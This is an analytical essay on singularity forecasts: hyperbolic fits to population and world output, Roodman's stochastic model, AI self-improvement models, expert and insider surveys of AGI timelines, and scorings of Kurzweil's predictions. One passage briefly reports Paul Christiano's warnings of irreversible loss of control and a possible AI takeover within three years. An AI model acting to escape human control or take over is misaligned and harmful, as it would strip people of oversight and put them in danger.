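The Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* page announced a two-day meeting in Vienna, timed for the predicted doomsday, on the sense and nonsense of such predictions. Its topics included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

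### Yakovenko's re-examination

The physicist Victor Yakovenko, who organised that meeting, had already refitted the curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), using population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of N, where N is the population. On such a graph, a simple hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero in the year of the singularity.

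From 1700 to 2000 the data lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, only a few years from the date in the 1960 paper. Before 1700 they follow a much flatter curve, which would reach zero in 3130. Yakovenko dates the change to about 1693, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled, and attributes it to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels. So the hyperbola with a date near 2030 describes only three centuries of growth, although von Foerster and his co-authors thought it described two millennia.

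After 2000 the points bend away from the line and never reach zero. Yakovenko therefore replaced the hyperbola with a formula that has a peak:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The extra term keeps the population finite near 2030 and leaves the curve almost identical to the old one far from that date. The formula gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062, whereas the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko reasons that a population cannot keep changing on a timescale shorter than a human life.

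The fit to past data is convincing, but the forecast is not. In the forecast, the population falls after 2030 as fast as it rose before only because the formula is symmetrical, and no data from before 2023 could show how fast a decline would be. The forecast maximum of 8.23 billion also looks too low already. The series Yakovenko used was at 8.062 billion in 2023, and growing by about 70 million a year, roughly the recent pace, it would have passed the maximum around the end of 2025. Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two later than 2030.

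### Johansen and Sornette's 2052

Forecasts can avoid the problem of falling birth rates by using economic output, which can keep accelerating even if population does not. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) analysed estimates of world population and economic output over the past two thousand years, together with share prices, including an American index extended back to 1790. All of these had grown faster than exponentially.

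The date was harder to determine because the data were few and noisy, so very different curves fitted almost equally well. The two physicists therefore tried several dates, checking how closely the data followed a hyperbolic law ending in each year. Curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration in population. When they fitted the date by computer instead, they got 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P index.

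To narrow the range, they added oscillations to the curve that shorten as the date approaches, a pattern they had found in breaking materials and stock market crashes. With these oscillations, the population and economic data both gave a date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits better, and the simpler fits disagreed by decades.

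Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before the singularity they predicted. They interpreted the peak as the rounding-off of a singularity that had already begun, because 80 years is only about 4% of the period they studied. They therefore kept their date even though growth no longer followed their curve, which requires growth to be fastest just before the end. Yakovenko later found that curves ending in 2040 or 2050 fit the population data well up to 2000, but that his formula with a peak could not match the later data if the peak came in either year.

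### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that history follows one smooth accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he modelled world output over two million years as a series of periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His preferred version of the model has three such periods.

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
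|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In this model, industry became dominant so late because it takes over gradually, and Hanson thought the world was still in the middle of the change. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

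Hanson then considered a fourth growth mode. If it were faster than industry by a factor similar to those of earlier transitions, the world economy would double in about two weeks, or in days according to his later version. To date the transition, he assumed that output would grow about as much under industry as it had under earlier modes. His preferred model put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past. Another way of counting growth gave 2067 or 2075, and a comparison with the evolution of animal brains gave 2072 or 2120. He concluded only that a transition was likely within the next century.

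Hanson tested his method by refitting the models using only data up to 1900. A simpler version, which added four exponential curves, predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth and put the full arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He therefore trusted the method more for growth rates than for dates.

Growth rates since 2000 also count against the preferred model. It implied that growth would speed up from a doubling every 15 years towards one every 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. The model's three modes include only two transitions, which is very little evidence about a third, however well the modes fit the past.

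The forecast depends on whether growth accelerated continuously or in steps. In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Karnofsky points out that growth since the Industrial Revolution could be either the continuation of a long acceleration or a new mode. If it was a new mode, the present rate could last for a long time and then jump with little warning. If the steps never stopped, and each mode lasted for about as many doublings as the one before but each doubling took a hundredth of the time, all the later modes together would last only about 1% as long as the present one. Growth would then become infinite at a definite date, as under continuous acceleration. Hanson expected the economy to reach physical limits first.

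### Roodman's 2047

Roodman, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to get a date from the whole historical record. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with four million people living on the equivalent of $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

Earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve through such data and treated the differences as errors. Roodman instead built chance into the growth process, so that a plague or an early invention affects everything that follows. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, he summarises the model informally as

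growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

Here Y is world output, s is a constant and δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on the size of the economy, such as wear and tear. B has the same role as k in the hyperbolic law. If B were zero, output would grow exponentially apart from the shocks. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which is strong evidence of acceleration.

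He then ran the model forward thousands of times. In simulations starting in 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. In one simulation it happened before 3000 BCE, and in others it had not happened by 5000 CE. In simulations starting from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

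The calculation behind this tiny probability allows for random events and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but assumes that the equation is right. Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before a given year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. If the model were correct, the actual results would be spread evenly across the range of forecasts. Instead, the model underestimated the industrial take-off, with output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 higher than in at least 90% of the simulations. It also overestimated recent growth, with all four values since 1990 low in the forecast range.

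That second error affects the date. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies that output should have grown by a factor of about 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. If B stays at 0.55 and the curve is fitted to this doubling, it reaches infinity in about 2060. The original curve also requires growth of about 9% a year in 2026, more than twice the average between 2000 and 2019, and growth has not accelerated in this way. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the full model gives a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043.

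Roodman did not present 2047 as his own forecast. Most economists who look at present conditions expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually catch up with rich ones. He wanted to challenge this view with the much longer historical record. He also pointed out that economists lack a good explanation for steady growth. The standard model, developed by Robert Solow, produces steady growth because it assumes technology improves at a constant rate. When Roodman let investment affect technology, as it does in reality, steady growth almost never occurred.

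That is a good reason to doubt that present growth rates will last forever, but it gives little reason to expect a change in the 2040s, since output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year for two centuries.

### How much the date depends on the data

Von Foerster and colleagues considered their date unusually secure. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own margin of error at about ten years.

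In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) use the same example to object that the predicted date changes with the last observation. They write that Charlemagne would have expected a singularity 300 years after his time, and Napoleon only 30 years after his. This misreads the 1960 paper, where the 300 years are a margin of error around 2027. Charlemagne's estimate would have been imprecise but not wrong, with a range of about 1727 to 2327.

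The objection is sound, and other fits support it better. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* calculates when growth would have become infinite if it had kept accelerating from its pace in different periods. Growth between the years 0 and 500 points to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the late twentieth century. Even a very close fit can give a false date. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), a simple hyperbola accounts for 99.6% of the variation in world output from the year 1 to 1973 but reaches infinity in 1987.

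| Data | Fitted by | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Population to 1700 | Yakovenko | 3130 |
| Population, 1700 to 2000 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| Population, last 2,000 years | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 |
| Population, last 2,000 years | Johansen and Sornette, simple fit | 2078 |
| World output, 1 to 1973 | *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* | 1987 |
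| World output, last 2 million years | Hanson, for comparison | 2004 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Roodman | 2047 |

Apart from the fit to population before 1700, the dates all lie within about 90 years of one another. They do not independently confirm one another, because they use much the same history, and for most of that history the output figures are little more than population multiplied by a subsistence income. The formula also tends to give a date in the near future whenever growth is fast. With k at 1 and growth at 2% a year, it puts the singularity 50 years away, whatever happened before. Fitting a hyperbola soon after a period of rapid growth will therefore give a singularity within a lifetime or so.

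### What the infinity means

Johansen and Sornette think a singularity in a formula marks an abrupt change of regime in the real system, as when water turns to steam. Others think it shows only that the formula stops working somewhere before that point. Nobody in this debate expects the number of people or dollars to become infinite.

Bellina and colleagues support the more sceptical reading with a mathematical argument. Real growth happens in separate steps, such as births and inventions, and a model that moves in steps never reaches infinity at a finite date. In Roodman's example, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764 and stays finite after any number of generations. It becomes infinite at a definite date only if the steps become infinitely short. Bellina and colleagues add that these models include none of the factors that would slow growth, such as scarce resources, so the date cannot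 show when growth will slow.

Population is the only case in which a prominent forecast date has passed, and it supports the claim that growth would undergo a change of regime. However, the change came more than fifty years early and made growth slower. If a change at any time and in either direction counts as a success, the claim is very hard to refute.

Roodman takes a position between the two, arguing that output cannot become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread, but could still increase enormously. He also simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows. Output rose sharply, then collapsed as the resources ran out. He concluded that the long-term path of the world economy is unstable and could lead to either explosive growth or collapse. The evidence supports this weaker conclusion better than it supports a specific date.

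### Whether AI could restore the feedback

If growth stopped accelerating because richer people have fewer children, it might accelerate again once AI can produce ideas. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. For thousands of years, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas. Then birth rates fell, and extra output no longer led to more people. With AI that can do research, extra output could buy more computers to produce ideas instead.

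Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, uses the same account to explain why growth accelerated over ten thousand years but has been steady for the past 150 in the richest countries. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that new ideas get harder to find, so even a constant rate of progress needs ever more people looking for them. If the number of people grows at a constant rate, so does the economy, which would explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. Growth can accelerate without limit if the number of people instead rises with output.

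AI would also remove a biological limit on growth. AI Impacts notes that the economy could hardly double in much less than 10 to 20 years unless machines can replace human labour or the number of children people have changes radically. It takes more than 20 years to raise and educate a new researcher, but a company can start another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the chips and electricity to run it.

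The speed of growth then depends on how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) models AI's ability, A, as growing exponentially while people design AI. If the growth rate rises in proportion to A once AI does the designing, then dA/dt = kA², which is the hyperbolic law again. Kendiukhov illustrated this case by assuming that human ability was 100 times that of AI in 2020 and that AI's ability doubled every 18 months. AI would match people in about ten years, and its ability would become infinite just over two years later. If the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, the result is a double exponential curve, like Kurzweil's. Ability then never becomes infinite, so there is no singularity date. Data from before AI takes over the designing cannot show which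 case is right, because both begin with the same exponential growth.

Economists also disagree about how strong the feedback is in the wider economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticizes models of explosive growth for depending on very exact assumptions about diminishing returns. Part of the feedback loop already exists, since companies can pay for computing and get new mathematics and software in return. It is unknown whether those ideas will raise output enough to keep paying for more computing.

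Even if AI restores the feedback, that will not justify the dates that forecasters took from the old curves. The forecasters assumed that acceleration would continue without a break, but it has been interrupted for more than fifty years. If it resumed today with Roodman's value for B and growth of 3.7% a year, the average for 2000 to 2019, the curve would reach infinity in about 50 years, in the 2070s. With AI the wait could be far shorter, because copying software is much faster than raising children, or the feedback could be too weak to produce a date. Any date would depend mainly on when AI can do research without people, which cannot be estimated from twelve thousand years of population and output figures.

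## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Many forecasters ask those who build or study AI when it will be able to do research without people, because past trends in computing and output cannot show this. The best-known answers are close to Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In spring 2026, a panel of experts gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work. Both dates depend heavily on how the question was worded, and the panel's date also assumes that such AI arrives this century. Many people at AI companies expect such AI much sooner.

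### From individual answers to one year

In the largest surveys, run by AI Impacts, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them name the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. The other half get three fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then average each year's probabilities across respondents. The headline date is the year this average reaches 50%.

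An invented example with three respondents shows what can get lost.

| | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 60% | 90% | 95% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Respondent C | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Average | 23% | 42% | 55% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 50% |

The average probability reaches 50% in about 2051, though A would bet on a date before 2035 and C on one well after 2055. Using the median probability for each year instead moves the 50% date to 2055. Averaging the years themselves would be misleading, because an answer can be only a little too early but can be too late by any amount. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that one question about automating all occupations had a median answer of 70 years and a mean of 784,000 years.

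A single year also doesn't show how unsure each expert is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel that began in 2025. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The survey behind "2040 to 2050"

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that people still cite for the claim that experts expect human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people and got 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and asked when respondents expected it, assuming science continued without major disruption. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and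 90% by 2075.

The 2040 date depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and the people most likely to reply had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They sent 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The median was 2048 among attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors. Only a tenth of the Greek members replied.

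Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three did, too few to show whether the others would have given later dates. They left out respondents who ticked "never", who made up 4% for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date.

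The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of AI matching typical workers, and a 75% chance within thirty years. Among the highly cited authors, the thirty-year figure was only 50%. These experts' date of 2040 is therefore for AI that matches typical workers, not for the singularity, and many of them thought the step from one to the other could take decades.

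### All tasks or all occupations

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Among other milestones, respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were asked to consider only feasibility and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

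The same question had produced an estimate of 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The estimate then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2022 survey was about a quarter of the size of the later one and covered only two venues, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that the extra venues had changed the results much.

In answer to another question, 774 researchers forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. They gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 forecast. The new date is hard to reconcile with the 2047 date for machines outperforming people at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should by then be able to take over every occupation too, yet the forecast put this 69 years later.

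Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for all occupations than for every task, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have taken "occupation" to mean only physical work, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider feasibility alone. The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a particularly difficult job may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

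Respondents did not always choose well when naming jobs that would be difficult for AI. Computer and mathematical occupations were the most common answer, with 91 responses, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners. Three years later, coding and mathematics are among AI's strongest fields.

Forecasts also depended heavily on whether the question fixed the probabilities or the dates. For the milestone of AI being able to do all tasks, people who named years for given probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while people who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away, in 2057. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

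Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, using the median probability for each year instead of the average.

| Milestone and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

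The combined date of 2073 is no more official than the others, and Adamczewski had very little confidence that the median is a better choice than the average. But it shows how much the famous date of 2047 depends on decisions made after the survey. Adamczewski also found that the result for tasks had been reported far more widely than the one for occupations, which is partly why 2047 became well known. The researchers surveyed disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

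### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had earlier run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 with 339 experts, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives their forecasts from a poll that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

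Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale and costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In each mainly non-physical occupation, the system must do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks better than a professional who outperformed 90% of colleagues in 2025. Physical work such as plumbing and surgery doesn't count, but a system that is superb at mathematics and mediocre at managing projects would not qualify.

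The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The well-known dates come from a second question, about when AGI would arrive if it came before 2100. Experts gave a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2047.

Quoting 2050 without this condition makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives only a rough overall forecast, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

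| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

To make the question possible to score, the institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and five years of argument about it should therefore answer 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar objection to another of the panel's questions and recommends asking separately about AI progress and about the panel's judgement. The institute corrected its description of that question but maintained that its main findings stood. The gap between AGI arriving and the panel agreeing that it has could be large, since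 prominent people in the field already disagree about whether the singularity has begun.

In summer 2025, the panel first forecast how large AI's impact would be in 2040, and it updated that forecast nine months later. Panelists divide their probability among the levels of a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

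Experts now give AI an average 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 by 2040, which is close to what Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. This is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians. It may also arise because some experts think AI could change the world as much as farming did without outperforming the best professionals in every office job.

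### Earlier dates from AI companies and forecasters

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of the American public. It found that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also think AI could handle at least 80% of their current jobs by then, compared with 5% of US workers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, all polled in August, and reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do.

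*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, September 2026). At a lecture in Toronto, he spoke of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026).

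Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has also given much earlier dates than the panel. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the Metaculus forecast was a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031. Those figures date from April 2026 or before, so they do not reflect results from later that year.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Much of the disagreement between these forecasts could come from differences in what they ask about. In the 2023 survey, the forecasts for two milestones that look almost the same were 69 years apart, and the milestones in the 2026 forecasts differ far more. One Nobel-level discovery would be enough for the Anthropic question, whereas the panel's AGI has to succeed in every office occupation at a reasonable price. Someone could consistently expect the discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050. Christiano's warning implies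 a substantial chance of very powerful AI by late 2029, but it isn't a forecast of AGI, and he could consider the risk high without thinking it more likely than not.

Forecasters who expect a fast change often track the automation of AI research instead of AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's timelines had shortened slightly by mid-2026.

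How long AGI would take after such a milestone depends on whether an intelligence explosion follows. If it does, the gap between the two definitions might be a year or two. If progress is still limited by experiments, chips or the difficulty of other kinds of work, the gap could be decades. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that, once AI did nearly all research, feedback would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer was about an even chance.

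### How much depends on who answers

Differing definitions cannot explain the gap between 91% of one group and 39% of another, because both groups answered the same question. Anthropic's staff may be better informed, since they work with AI every day and some see models before release. In the same survey, 59% of them said a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to join an AI company, and staff who own shares benefit if others expect the same. The figures do not show how much of the gap is due to better information and how much to these other influences.

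The question about people's own jobs is a poorer comparison, because an AI company employs many programmers, while the wider workforce includes many nurses, cooks and drivers. Even if everyone agreed about AI's future abilities, Anthropic's staff would expect it to do more of their work than other workers would expect it to do of theirs.

Selection also affects surveys of independent experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that these surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. The known differences among academics and conference audiences are modest. The groups' forecasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey differed by at most ten years, and researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks 11 years earlier than the rest of the 2023 sample.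 The divide between people at AI companies and nearly everyone else is wider. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

Recent events favour the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to take company leaders seriously about the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, which requires success in many occupations where progress has been harder to measure.

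### How much the panel missed after May

The panel's near-term forecasts went out of date quickly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Three days before the poll closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In late October, Todd thought models were on track to reach six hours by the end of the year. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, which now looks years too late.

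Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In 2025, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, four months after the panel's latest poll.

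Some of the disagreement with Christiano may therefore be due to new results that came out between May and November. But new results explain little of the gap between the panel and Anthropic's staff, since the staff answered in August, before the breakthroughs in mathematics.

The news might also not bring the experts' date into line with the insiders'. After the rapid progress between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers brought their date for all tasks forward by 13 years. If the panel's experts moved their median by the same amount, it would be 2037, still assuming that AGI arrives this century.

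## How earlier forecasts of AI and society turned out

Few of the dates forecast for superhuman AI have passed. Good's dates proved wrong, and the end of Vinge's range, 2030, is still ahead. Because this record is too short to judge such forecasts by, researchers have scored futurists' predictions about computers, medicine, transport and daily life. Independent scorers usually find that between a quarter and a half came true, although a strict scorer finds far fewer. Futurists who score their own predictions tend to report that more than 85% came true. In a more careful test that began in 2022, forecasters gave probabilities and underestimated how much AI would improve in three years.

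### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% figure that his admirers quote combines the entirely correct and "essentially correct" predictions. By "essentially correct" he meant only a few years from coming true, which he thought close enough because the book made its predictions by decade. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he repeated the figure and gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss.

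In a different tally published earlier in 2010, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the same book and rated 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wanted people with no stake in the result to score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, according to the notes on method for *Assessing Kurzweil*. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, worked separately and gave harsher ratings.

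| Scorer of the 2009 predictions | Statements in the book | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 | 30% | 57% |

"Right" here includes "essentially correct" and "weakly true". The remaining statements were partly correct or impossible to decide. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

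Kurzweil complained that critics pick out his misses and ignore his hits. That was a fair reply to the blogger whose list of seven apparent errors prompted his first tally. Armstrong's volunteers, however, worked from a list of all the predictions. The volunteers may have made mistakes, for instance by not knowing that a product was already on sale, but some of Kurzweil's hits were also easy. One volunteer thought it was already fairly obvious in 1999 that China would be a powerful economic player ten years later, though another reader replied that Japan had also looked unstoppable until its growth collapsed around 1990.

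Armstrong later ran the same exercise on 105 statements about 2019, with 34 assessors and much worse results. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, reports that 52% came out as flatly false, and that false or weakly false outnumbered true or weakly true by almost three to one. The assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all of them about virtual reality and all judged false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images of the speakers.

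While grading Kurzweil's earlier predictions, one reader of Armstrong's post thought that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did much better on software. After skimming the predictions for 2019, the same reader thought this was even more true of them. Kurzweil wrongly expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips by 2019, but he correctly expected wide use of neural networks and good machine translation. This difference matters for his later dates because his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is now mainly about software, while his forecast for 2045 depends on the price of hardware and on links between brains and computers, where his record is weaker.

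Some of his defenders say he gets the events right and the dates wrong. Even if they are right, the singularity could come much later than 2045. If everything arrives ten years later than he expects, it would come in 2055. If everything takes twice as long, the 40 years from his 2005 book to 2045 become 80, and it would come in 2085.

### How wording and counting change the score

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly" used by 2009. He scored this as correct because most chips made for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices already had vertically stacked layers. Rennie agreed about most of the facts but scored the prediction as wrong, because he considered a niche product too rare to count as "commonly" used. He cites a 2008 market survey which forecast that three-dimensional chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, but only 6% of the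 rest of the chip market.

Kurzweil also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. In 2009 this was false of laptops, but true of portable computers overall if music players, cameras and phones count. Kurzweil counts them, and notes that in his original sentence he mentioned devices that make phone calls and give directions.

How a forecast is divided into separate predictions can greatly change its score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, which gave the forecast a score of 50%. It would have failed if counted as a single prediction about a new kind of road.

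Dan Luu, a software engineer, scored futurists much more strictly. He took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people he already knew to be right or wrong, and judged each prediction by its literal wording. Kurzweil got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others had been too vague to score or had written mainly about dates still to come.

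Strict marking penalises detailed predictions, because one wrong part makes the whole prediction false. Kurzweil predicted that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this false because only the part about book-sized computers was true. If a prediction has five independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, all five will be right only 17% of the time. Kurzweil's score of 7% therefore means that his predictions rarely came true in full and on time, though more than 7% of what he expected may have been right.

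Luu also objected to how Armstrong added up the ratings for 2019. Armstrong pooled every vote, although some assessors had skipped statements. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 statements (about 3%) rounded to "true", compared with 12% of the pooled votes. But averaging also helps Kurzweil, because only 32 statements (30%) rounded to "false", compared with about half of the votes. Both shares fell because averaging moves disputed statements towards the middle of the scale.

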